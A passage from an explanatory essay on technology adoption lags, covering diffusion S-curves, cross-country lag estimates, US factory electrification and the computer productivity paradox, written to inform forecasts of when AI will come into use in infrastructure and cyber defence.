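# Adoption Lags after Technical Feasibility, and What They Mean for AI Deployment Dates in Infrastructure and Cyber Defence

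## What an adoption lag is and how long lags have been

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from the people who first make it work to the firms, households and public bodies that could use it. It usually takes years and has often taken decades. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly try to predict the year in which a system will first be able to do a task, such as finding a flaw in software or balancing the flows on an electricity network. But a power company or security team wants to know when it will have such a system in use. If AI can first do the task in 2027, the power company might have it in 2028, 2035 or 2060.

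The length of an adoption lag depends on what one counts. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of performance at which a task becomes technically possible for AI. The *capability date* is the date when the first AI system reaches that threshold. The *deployment date* is the date when a stated share of the organisations in a sector have the capability in working use. The choice of share matters because the date for a tenth of electricity distributors may be decades earlier than the date for nine-tenths. *Adoption* is the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a sector, a country or the world.

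An *adoption lag* is the time from a stated starting event to a stated level of use. The starting event may be invention, the first working demonstration or the first sale, and the level of use may be anything from the first user to near-universal use, so a lag means little unless both are given. For a security team, the natural end point is often the completion of *remediation*, the process of repairing a software vulnerability, from confirming it to installing the fix on the affected machines. For *critical infrastructure* (power, water, health care, finance, communications and other systems whose failure would endanger the public), the end point may be the day the technology is running in the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment, called *operational technology*, and not just in the office.

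The number of adopters (*extent of use*) also does not show how much each adopter uses the technology (*intensity of use*). A survey that asks only whether a firm "uses AI" will count a utility with one trial licence the same as a utility that plans its whole network with the software.

Much of the delay is the time taken by *complementary investment*, meaning investment in the buildings, skills, data, procedures and reorganisation a technology needs before it pays off. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, gives the example of the motor car, which needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as car factories. Such needs tend to be greatest for a *general-purpose technology*, one that improves for decades and is used in most industries. The best-known example is factory electrification.

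### The S-curve and hybrid corn

Plot the share of potential adopters who have taken up a technology against time and the result usually looks like a stretched letter S, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few are left to convert. Economists commonly model this *S-curve* with the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here t is time and K is the ceiling, the share that eventually adopts, which may be well below 100%. b sets the speed of diffusion, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The share reaches half its ceiling at t = −a/b. Diffusion is fastest at that point, and the curve is symmetrical about it.

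The share grows at a rate of b × share × (1 − share/K), so growth is slow both when few have adopted and when few are left to adopt. Under this formula, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, which is nine years if b is 0.5 per year and 44 if b is 0.1. The climb from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling takes as long as the climb from 10 to 55 per cent, which is one reason people who watch a technology in its first years so easily misjudge it.

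In a 1957 article, the economist Zvi Griliches used the curve to study the spread of hybrid corn seed through the Midwestern United States. Fink and colleagues treat that article as the starting point of the theory of diffusion. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each area and attributed the differences between areas largely to profit. Seed producers developed and sold hybrids first where they expected the best return, so less profitable areas got suitable seed later (a later curve, through a). Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster and in the end more completely where the gain over the old varieties was larger (a higher b and a higher K).

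The farmers seemed slow partly because no available product would grow well in their district. A lag measured from invention therefore includes the suppliers' delay as well as the customers'.

Hybrid seed was also easy to adopt, because a farmer could try it on one field for one season. Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study applied a similar method to twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Most of these, as Fink and colleagues point out, required firms to buy new equipment, so a firm had to make a significant investment before it saw any savings. A power company replacing its control systems faces a decision much more like that of Mansfield's railways than that of Griliches's farmers.

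Several mechanisms can produce an S-curve, so a good fit does not identify the cause. In one family of models, potential adopters differ, for instance in size or staff skills, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for a firm like itself. In another, firms influence each other because they learn from earlier adopters, because the gain shrinks as competitors adopt, or because adopting early brings an advantage. What would shorten the lag depends on the mechanism. Publicity and demonstration projects help if firms are waiting for information, but do little for a small utility that already understands the technology and cannot afford the integration work.

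The logistic curve also describes only how many users have adopted a technology, not how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years and found that technologies do not follow a logistic path once the measure includes intensity of use. For example, the number of firms with a computer levels off when every firm has one, but firms can keep adding computers after that.

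### Estimates over two centuries

Adopter counts like Griliches's exist for few technologies and few countries. The long-run estimates that people quote therefore rely on a different kind of data, from which researchers infer the lags.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and concluded that countries had adopted them, on average, 45 years after invention. Their raw material was national totals, such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships, the passenger-kilometres travelled by rail or the number of personal computers. The draft that preceded the article, Comin and Hobijn (2008), *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, lays out how one gets from such totals to a lag. The authors model the logarithm of the quantity in each country as a sum of a constant for that country, terms for its income, a steady trend, and a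 term proportional to

ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The expression in the brackets is simply the number of years since the technology arrived. Its logarithm rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens. So if two countries are alike in income and one has a curve that is still bending sharply while the other's is nearly straight, the country with the sharp bend must have received the technology more recently. The height of the curve plays no part in this; it goes into the constant, which reflects how intensively the country uses the technology.

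For merchant shipping, for example, Comin and Hobijn measure the lag from 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat design. They use the bend in each country's tonnage series to estimate when steam and motor ships arrived. Their estimates are 1813 for the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 for Argentina (80 years), 1901 for Japan (113 years) and 1959 for Nigeria (171 years).

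The procedure often fails. The authors discard an estimate if it places a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, or if its margin of uncertainty is too wide. In the 2008 draft, 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs survived. The losses are not random. They include countries whose records begin long after the technology arrived, and some African countries where decolonisation or civil war disrupted the normal path of adoption.

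Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, estimated intensity alongside the lag, and got an average lag of 42 years. The WIPO paper by Fink and colleagues added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), for 31 technologies in 139 countries, and arrived at 41. Earlier versions of the same work had given slightly higher figures: 47 years in the 2008 draft, and 44 in Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*

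The agreement among these studies is less reassuring than it looks, because they all draw on the same historical database and infer lags from curves in the same way. A fault in either would affect all of them, and the farm technologies show signs of one. In the WIPO estimates, the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years from 1892 for tractors, and all 51 years from 1910 for fertiliser. Both lags end in 1961, which is more likely to be the year a statistical series begins than the year dozens of countries started using both technologies.

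Lags also vary widely around the average. In the WIPO estimates the standard deviation is 35 years, almost as large as the mean, and the middle 80 per cent of lags run from 7 years to 81. The average lag was 49 years for electricity (counted from 1882), 51 for the telephone (from 1876), 14 for personal computers (from 1973) and 6 for the internet (from 1983). The table gives some others, with the event from which each lag is counted and the quantity used to infer arrival.

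| Technology | Clock starts | Quantity tracked | Average lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788, first US steamboat patent | Tonnage in use | 119 |
| Cars | 1885, Daimler's first petrol-driven vehicle | Cars in use | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | Electricity generated | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | Vehicles in use | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978, multi-megawatt turbine at Tvind, Denmark | Electricity generated | 23 |
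| 3G | 2001, public launch in Japan | People within network coverage | 7 |
| 4G | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | People within network coverage | 2 |

Adoption lags vary more between technologies than between countries. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies, taken alone, account for 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28 per cent. The overall average is therefore a poor starting point for a forecast. Before using any number from this literature, a forecaster has to decide which past technology the AI system resembles, and choosing wind power rather than 4G changes the estimate by two decades.

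### What the figures time

These studies measure the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They do not measure when most firms or households there had it. By this measure, a country had adopted the steamship once a few shipping lines there ran steamers.

The gap between arrival and use can be large, and it has grown. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer compare two pairs of countries. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years later than Britain, on their estimate, whereas computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after the United States. Yet the difference in the amount of use, relative to the size of the economy, went the other way. The lagging country was behind by a factor of about 2.5 in ships and about 5 in computers. Comin and Mestieri find the same pattern across their whole sample: over two centuries poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival dates while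 falling further behind in intensity. In the WIPO estimates developing economies use a technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, and cars only about a quarter as intensively, even after an allowance for income. (Mobile networks are the exception, with developing economies level or ahead.)

The 41-year figure is the wrong number to add to a capability date. It is too long for an American or German utility because it is a worldwide average, and fewer than a quarter of the country and technology pairs in the WIPO data belong to advanced economies. Fink and colleagues' trend lines imply a typical lag of about 23 years in advanced economies and 35 in developing ones for an invention of 1900, and about 13 years in both for an invention of 1980. In another respect the figure is too short, because it measures only the time until a technology arrives in a country, while a deployment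 date requires a stated share of a sector to have it working.

For AI that people reach through the internet, the lag that these studies measure, from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, has nearly disappeared. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70 per cent of worldwide traffic to generative AI services at launch but only about 25 per cent a month later, so the services reached other countries within weeks. The remaining lag is the time from arrival to working use inside organisations. The cross-country estimates leave this out, so anyone calculating a deployment date needs another source for it.

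### Whether lags have become shorter

The most quoted finding in this literature, after the averages, is that lags have shrunk. Comin and Hobijn calculate that the adoption lag is 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. The rate of decline is almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology did not start the trend. They add that the trend "cannot go on forever". At that rate, the internet's six-year lag would have shrunk to zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s.

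Fink and colleagues put the decline more starkly in their abstract, from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Their own table of lags does not support this. Only two of its 31 technologies, 3G and 4G, date from after 2000, and their average lag is about 5 years. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 average roughly 17 years, which is probably the source of the 15-year figure, and the earlier ones average about 55. Both sets of numbers show lags getting shorter, but the 15-year figure for post-2000 technologies is not reliable enough to base a forecast on.

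A more basic worry is that nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for something invented in 2009. Suppose a technology reaches 100 countries at even intervals over 80 years, so the true average lag is 40 years. An observer 14 years after its invention will find it in only 17 or 18 countries, with an average lag of 7 years, and may conclude that diffusion has become much faster when it has not changed. The WIPO series for 4G also end 14 years after launch, in 2023.

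For the countries in the sample, the short record does not appear to explain much of the reported decline. The estimated lags for 4G could be as long as 14 years, but 99 per cent of them are 4 years or less. If the short record were holding the estimates down, they would be spread out up to the limit. The same holds for personal computers, invented in 1973, for which 99 per cent of the estimated lags are 19 years or less. The problem is that many countries are missing from the sample, and the estimates for the others cannot show how long their lags would have been. Fink and colleagues have data on 4G for 54 of their 139 countries and usable estimates for 32. For 2G they keep 23 of 110.

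A second distortion comes from the choice of technologies. Comin and Mestieri started from a database of 104 technologies and kept the 25 with good coverage of rich and poor countries and of the early phase of diffusion. Fink and colleagues also limit their study to major technologies in wide use. Inventions that never spread have no adoption lag to measure, so every average here covers only successes, and a forecast for a new AI tool also has to allow for the chance that it will never be adopted. The selection can also make lags seem to have shortened more over time than they did, because a technology from 1990 that will take 80 years to spread is not yet in wide use and is left out, while one from 1900 that spread as slowly has had time to enter the sample.

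The WIPO paper allows a small test of this. Seven of the technologies that Comin and Mestieri had already covered date from between 1950 and 1983: an improved steel furnace, three kinds of surgery, cellphones, personal computers and the internet. Their average lag is 13 years on the WIPO estimates. Solar power, wind power and electric cars come from the same decades but were not on the earlier list. Including them raises the average for the period to just under 20 years. Those three alone average about 39 years, only slightly less than the figure for the whole two centuries. The sample is tiny, but these three are the most relevant cases in it for a question about electricity grids, and they show little acceleration.

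None of the papers corrects for either problem. Comin and Mestieri test their results in many ways, including a check for technologies that a successor made obsolete, such as the telegraph, but they do not check for short records or for inventions that never spread. They assume that their 25 technologies represent everything invented in the period. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that missing data on old, slow technologies probably makes the lags of poor countries look shorter than they were. Fink and colleagues advise caution about the speed-up since 1990 in advanced economies because the finding rests on 12 observations.

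Even with perfect records, the lags for the newest technologies would not be comparable with those for the oldest. The lag for solar power is measured from a laboratory cell and the lag for electric cars from a prototype at a symposium, but the lags for 2G, 3G and 4G are measured from the day a company first offered the service to the public, after years of development. The endpoints differ too. Adoption of ships and cars is measured by machines in use, while adoption of mobile networks is measured by the number of people living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a suitable phone. Two technologies could therefore spread at much the same pace, yet one could have a short lag from commercial launch to coverage and the other a long lag from patent to tonnage.

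4G is arguably not a new technology in the sense that the steamship was. Comin and Hobijn distinguish the first version of a technology, such as the first tractor, from a new version of an old one, such as a later model of tractor. A phone company that installed 4G already had customers, masts and engineers from 3G, so most of the complementary investment was in place. Some AI will likewise arrive as a better model behind a service that an organisation already pays for and has learned to use, and a two-year lag like 4G's may be plausible there. The comparison is weaker for a utility putting its first AI system into a control room, because it has no earlier version to replace.

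## Factory electrification in the United States, 1880s to 1929

The cross-country studies count electricity's lag from 1882, when electric power went on sale in the United States. If the lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, the American lag was close to zero. But electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899. Their share passed 50 per cent only shortly before 1920, and the best-known productivity gains came in the following decade. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers were taking so long to raise productivity, and economists have treated it as a model case ever since.

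*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which draws on engineering journals of the time, is the main source for this early history. Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, when motors usually had less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague introduced reliable motors of a more useful size, and by late 1886 about 250 of them were running in American cities. Printers and makers of clothing and textiles were among the first to buy motors, because they needed clean workplaces and steady machine speeds.

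Electricity was also often cheaper than steam for a small workshop. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one could run on 1.5, according to an 1891 lecture that appears in Devine (1982), *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. A big mill with an efficient engine lacked this incentive to switch, and the young power companies charged a lot for large amounts of current, where they could supply it at all.

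### Shafts, groups and single motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Other belts ran up through holes in the floors to the storeys above. The network turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and friction consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

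The shafts also determined the shape of the building. One textile manufacturer estimated that he lost one horsepower to friction for every 100 feet of shafting, so it made sense to keep machines close to the engine by stacking them on several floors. Such buildings needed reinforcement to carry the weight of the machinery (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*).

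At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained access to cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as before. A few old plants kept this arrangement until the 1960s.

*Group drive* gave each group of machines its own motor and a short line shaft. The General Electric plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to use it on a large scale, with 43 motors in about 40 shops. If one shop worked overtime, the company no longer had to turn the shafting in all the others, and a broken shaft stopped only the shop it served. Architects also gained some freedom. The Keating Wheel Company's factory of 1897 had shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, and driving them all from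 one engine would have been very awkward. Inside each shop, though, the machines still stood along a shaft, under its belts.

*Unit drive* gave every machine its own motor, usually mounted on the machine itself, and eliminated the shafts. Since wires could carry power across a large site with little loss, manufacturers no longer had to stack floors around an engine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link unit drive to the spread of single-storey plants, which could have lighter walls because nothing heavy hung from the ceiling. Managers could place machines in the order the work followed, so materials travelled less far and doubled back less. With the space overhead clear, cranes could move loads anywhere in the building. A failed motor stopped only one machine, and engineers could alter one department while the rest of the plant kept running.

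Manufacturers who had adopted electric drive often reported 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised these reports at a technical meeting in 1901. They came from firms pleased with their investment and may overstate the typical gain, but even a fraction of the reported gain would have far exceeded the saving in energy. Fuel or purchased current made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, so it reduced production costs by less than 1 per cent.

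### What held electrification back

An owner who added motors to an old plant saved little. The large savings required a new layout and often a new building, so a firm would have had to scrap a working steam plant to get them. David and Wright argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. Devine finds that power companies had more success with firms that were building new premises than with firms that already generated their own electricity.

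The national horsepower totals in Devine's 1982 report fit this explanation. Between 1909 and 1919, the capacity of electric motors in factories rose from 4.6 to 15.6 million horsepower, while the capacity of engines and water wheels that drove machinery directly hardly changed, falling from 14.0 to 13.8 million. Manufacturers were adding electric capacity while keeping most of the old equipment. They did not retire it in bulk until the 1920s, and by 1929 direct-drive capacity had fallen by a third, to 9.3 million.

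The price of electricity was another obstacle. In 1909, 64 per cent of factory motor capacity ran on current that manufacturers generated themselves, so a firm that wanted electric drive often had to build a power station first. By 1919, 57 per cent ran on purchased current. David and Wright place the turning point at 1914–17, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms and their generating capacity overtook that of factories' own plants.

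Cheap power depended on large steam turbines, which cost less per unit of capacity the bigger they were, and on alternating current, which utilities could send over long distances. But a large turbine was profitable only if it served enough customers. Samuel Insull of the Commonwealth Edison Company gained those customers by merging small utilities and their markets into one system. David and Wright note that utilities also had to largely escape regulation by town and city governments before investors would pay for regional networks.

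Even with cheap power, engineers disagreed about how to use it. In the 1890s most of them advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, for all but the largest machines, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in groups. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be sized for their average load plus a margin, whereas a motor that serves one machine has to meet that machine's peak.

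The machines also had to change. Toolmakers had built them for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for unit drive. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan argued that there would be no lasting progress until manufacturers designed the motor and the tool for each other. In 1926 F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, told a machine-tool exhibition that unit drive seemed to be more common than group drive in new installations, but that the choice between them depended on operating conditions. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

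A manufacturer who kept his line shafts in 1900 may have had good reason, because the equipment that would justify replacing them was unfinished and few people knew how to design a factory around it. Some power companies supplied this expertise along with electricity. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

### The electrification curve

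Devine's horsepower table allows a comparison of electrification with the logistic curve. The curve and related calculations here are new work based on his data, not published estimates. They use rounded shares of 5 per cent for 1899 and 50 per cent for 1919, and assume a ceiling of 100 per cent.

On a logistic curve with that ceiling, ln(share / (1 − share)) rises in a straight line over time. It goes from −2.94 at 5 per cent to zero at 50 per cent in 20 years, so the slope b is 2.94/20, or about 0.147 a year. The curve predicts a share of 81 per cent in 1929 and a climb from 10 to 90 per cent in about 30 years.

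| Year | Electric motors' share of factory mechanical drive, % | Fitted curve, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1899 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1909 | 24.7 | 19 |
| 1919 | 53.1 | 50 |
| 1929 | 78.4 | 81 |
| 1939 | 86.1 | 95 |

The prediction for 1929 is close, partly because the shares used to fit the curve were rounded. With the exact shares for 1899 and 1919, the slope is 0.155 and the prediction is 84 per cent. The curve fits 1939 less well, probably because the true ceiling was below 100 per cent. Devine's figures for 1954 imply a share of about 87 per cent, almost the same as in 1939. If 87 per cent was the ceiling, the share took 27 years, from about 1902 to 1929, to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths.

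A forecaster who fitted the same curve to the shares for 1889 and 1899 would have found a slope of 0.29, twice as steep, and predicted that motors would reach half of factory drive by 1909. They reached only a quarter. The first adopters were the printers, small workshops and mills near water power for whom electricity already made sense, and their speed was a poor guide to how soon the owner of a large steam plant would follow.

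Horsepower is also an imperfect measure of adoption. Factories on group drive and unit drive both count as electric, although only unit drive gave a factory full freedom to rearrange its work. And because unit drive needs more motor capacity, a firm that switched from group drive raised the national electric share without replacing any steam engines. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which system factories used, so there is no adoption curve for unit drive. Devine infers from engineering debates, machine design and the supply of power that it became the most common method during the late 1910s and the 1920s.

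### The productivity surge and its causes

*Total factor productivity* is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before the end of the First World War, and by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright. In the indexes that Devine reproduces, factory output rose by 64 per cent over those ten years, while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent.

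Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause. They also find that capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. One would expect this if manufacturers were removing shafts, putting up lighter buildings and running more work through the same machines.

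But they do not credit electricity alone. Before 1914 more than a million European immigrants arrived each year. The war interrupted the flow, and legislation in the 1920s cut it off. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep their workers.

David and Wright find that output per hour and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries. If firms had simply responded to more expensive labour by buying more machinery, output per unit of capital should have fallen where output per hour rose most. The pattern favours the view that firms were reorganising their factories, but it cannot separate the effect of the motors from that of a steadier and better-educated workforce, and the two probably reinforced each other.

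Other economists doubt that electricity was a common cause. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, a discussion paper on the United States from 1899 to 1941, measures labour quality better and covers more sectors than earlier studies, and its estimates of productivity growth are lower. It also finds growth in many sectors, but attributes this to many different kinds of innovation. The count of 13 groups out of 14 is consistent with either explanation, since industries can improve at the same time for different reasons.

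The date of the surge is also disputed. Ristuccia and Solomou separate the long-run trend in American output per worker from the business cycle and find that trend growth rose between 1906 and 1924, then held steady at the higher rate. On their reading, part of the 1920s boom was cyclical, and the improvement began when electric motors still supplied less than a quarter of factory power.

Evidence from Britain supports a loose link between electricity and productivity. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. Total factor productivity in its manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6 per cent before the war, but this was still far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that schooling was one reason, because American high schools were producing the adaptable workers that electrified factories needed, while Britain let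 its apprenticeships decline without replacing them.

They also report that by the end of the 1930s British manufacturing had electrified about as fully as American manufacturing. Ristuccia and Solomou put Britain, Germany and Japan ten to fifteen years behind the United States in the mid-1920s, and find that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as British or German ones for much of the interwar period. The two accounts differ partly because they measure different things, since a British factory could run entirely on electric motors and still use far less electricity per worker than an American one.

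Germany used about as much electricity per worker as Britain, yet its output per worker grew by 2.8 per cent a year in 1925–38, hardly faster than in its good periods before the war. Ristuccia and Solomou point to the lost war, hyperinflation, the depression and state controls, and conclude that electrification may have been necessary for faster growth but was not sufficient. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, a working paper that adds France to the same four countries, finds that productivity gains from electricity varied widely between countries and industries, with no general boost. Adoption dates are therefore much firmer evidence about lags than the dates of the productivity gains.

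### Where the clock starts

The length of the adoption lag depends on the start and end points chosen. Electric motors supplied half of factory drive about 37 years after power was first sold in 1882, and nearly 80 per cent after 47 years. (David dates the first Edison stations to 1881, which adds a year.) Measured from the arrival of cheap regional power in 1914–17, the lag to nearly 80 per cent is 12 to 15 years. That figure understates how long adoption took, because motors already supplied more than a quarter of factory drive at the start of that period.

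The choice of capability date depends on what electricity had to be able to do. If a motor only had to turn a machine, the date was 1883 at the latest. If a large manufacturer had to be able to run a whole plant on purchased power for less than the cost of steam, the date was decades later for many firms, and much of the 37 years was spent developing the technology and its supply. Countries that electrified later could skip some of those steps. Japanese factories relied on steam for a much shorter period than American ones, and by the mid-1920s the electric share of their power was following a similar path.

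## Computers and the missing productivity gains, 1970s to 2000s

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had been spending heavily on computers for years, but economists found little return in the national figures. This became known as the *Solow paradox*, and David compared the computer with the electric motor to explain it.

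*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. In American business outside farming, it grew by a little under 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but by only about 1.5 per cent from 1973 to 1995, as computers spread through offices. Growth returned to a little under 3 per cent from 1995 to 2004, then fell to about 1.3 per cent over the following decade. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the faster rate, compared with 47 years at 1.5 per cent.

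### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, asked how much computers should have added to growth in the first place. They used *growth accounting*, a method that Solow had helped to establish, which divides the growth of output among the inputs that produced it. For any one input,

contribution to output growth = income share × growth rate of the input

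An input's income share is the part of the value of output that pays for its use. If firms pay 1 per cent of their income for the use of computers, and competition keeps that payment equal to what the computers add, then 10 per cent more computing equipment should raise output by 0.1 per cent.

Most firms own their computers, so nobody observes this payment directly. Oliner and Sichel estimated it as the rent an owner would have to charge. Between 1970 and 1992 a dollar of computing equipment had to earn 12.3 cents a year to match the return on other business capital, plus 24.3 cents to cover its loss of value, because the machines became obsolete so quickly. Even at this high rent of 36.6 cents, the stock was so small that the payments averaged 0.6 per cent of business income. The quantity of equipment, adjusted for quality, grew by 27.6 per cent a year. The contribution was therefore

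0.006 × 27.6% ≈ 0.17 percentage points a year

or 0.16 in the authors' own calculation, which works year by year. Total business output grew by 2.77 per cent a year. To make up for the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s, which Oliner and Sichel put at about one and a half points, computers growing at this rate would have needed an income share of more than 5 per cent, about nine times the actual one. In 1993 they still made up only 2 per cent of the value of business equipment and structures. Railways had made up about 18 per cent of business capital in 1890.

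The formula gives computers an ordinary return, so it would miss any extra benefit. Oliner and Sichel therefore tried more generous assumptions. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had used survey data from the market-research company International Data Corporation, covering 367 large firms, to estimate that a dollar of computing equipment returned 81 cents a year. That would raise the contribution to 0.35 percentage points in 1987–91. Alan Krueger had found that workers who used computers earned 10 to 15 per cent more than others. The share of workers using them rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989, so if the whole premium reflected higher output, computers added at most 0.38 points a year. Oliner and Sichel also counted software and computer staff as well as hardware, at ordinary returns, and got 0.40 points for 1987–93.

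A contribution of 0.4 points is worth having, but it would be easy to miss in figures that were falling for other reasons. The calculation does not explain why productivity growth slowed around 1973, and the slowdown may have had nothing to do with computers.

Oliner and Sichel were less successful at forecasting. They expected computing to contribute 0.44 points in 2003 in their middle scenario and 0.56 in their optimistic one. A third "takeoff" scenario, based on David's argument, assumed that the return on computers climbs once about half of workers use them. It gave 0.99 points, but they saw no sign that the takeoff had begun. Real business investment in computers then more than quadrupled in the second half of the 1990s. In 2000 they put the contribution of hardware and software in the late 1990s at close to a full point, about what the takeoff scenario had given for 2003. A technology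 with a tiny share of the capital stock can become important within a few years if firms suddenly buy much more of it, and growth accounting cannot be used to predict when they will.

### Output that the statistics missed

Computers may also have produced benefits that statisticians failed to count, such as more convenient banking or a wider choice of financial products. Oliner and Sichel tested this by assuming that every dollar of recorded output from computers came with an unrecorded dollar. That assumption doubled computers' estimated contribution for 1970–92 to 0.32 points, which is still modest.

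Many of the services that are hard to measure also do not enter gross domestic product (GDP) directly. When a bank serves a manufacturer, its service is an input to the manufacturer's product, and GDP counts only the final product to avoid double counting. With double counting removed, financial services other than insurance accounted for 3.3 per cent of GDP in 1992, so even a large unrecorded improvement in them would have had little effect on GDP.

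Mismeasurement would also have had to become much worse around 1973 to explain the slow years, but statisticians had been missing improvements in new products long before then. In 1961 the Stigler Committee report, an official review of American price statistics, identified much the same faults, when the products causing trouble were televisions, synthetic fabrics and drugs.

The mismeasurement explanation returned after 2004, when productivity growth slowed again while smartphones and free online services spread. *Does the United States have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) found little evidence for it. Official figures already understated improvements in computer hardware before 2004, when the United States made more of that hardware at home. Correcting the error therefore adds more to growth before 2004 than afterwards, which makes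 the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger.

### Time to reorganise

David argued that firms had computers but had not yet rebuilt their work around them, like the factory owners who bolted an electric motor to their old line shafts. David and Wright later quantified the comparison. Computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 18.4 per cent in 1992. From this they judged that the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as American factories were electrified at the start of the twentieth century, which would mean that Solow was looking for the gains some twenty years too early.

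However, these shares value computers at constant prices, and Oliner and Sichel show how misleading that can be when prices fall as fast as computer prices did. Computers made up 17.8 per cent of business investment in equipment and structures in 1993 at 1987 prices, but 7.6 per cent at the prices firms paid. Choosing another base year could produce almost any figure. Counting users gives a different result. By 1993, 47 per cent of American workers used a computer at work, which is similar to the electric share of factory power shortly before 1920, just before the productivity surge. The comparison with electricity is therefore too loose to date anything to within a decade or two. David and Wright themselves warned against forecasting from it, because the resemblance could be a coincidence and the later spread of computers depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

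Evidence from individual firms is more convincing. Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed large American companies from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in their stocks of computers with changes in their output. An early draft, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, covered 600 firms and found that computers made a positive contribution even over one year. In the version published in 2003, which covered 527 firms, the one-year contribution was about what one would expect from an ordinary investment, but the contribution over five to seven years was up to five times as large.

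This pattern would appear if firms bought computers first and then spent several years changing procedures and retraining staff. It could also appear if new managers bought computers and cut waste at the same time, or if the data on computer stocks contained random errors, which would obscure one-year changes more than seven-year ones. Still, the finding supports a delay of several years between installing computers and getting most of the benefit, in firms that already had some.

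The explanations are also compatible. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, a sequel to David's work on the dynamo, treats mismeasurement, exaggerated expectations and slow reorganisation as things to expect together while an economy adapts to a general-purpose technology.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money as well as time, and company accounts and national statistics record most of the cost as an ordinary expense. An early version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) sets out a theory, also called the productivity J-curve, of how this distorts measured productivity.

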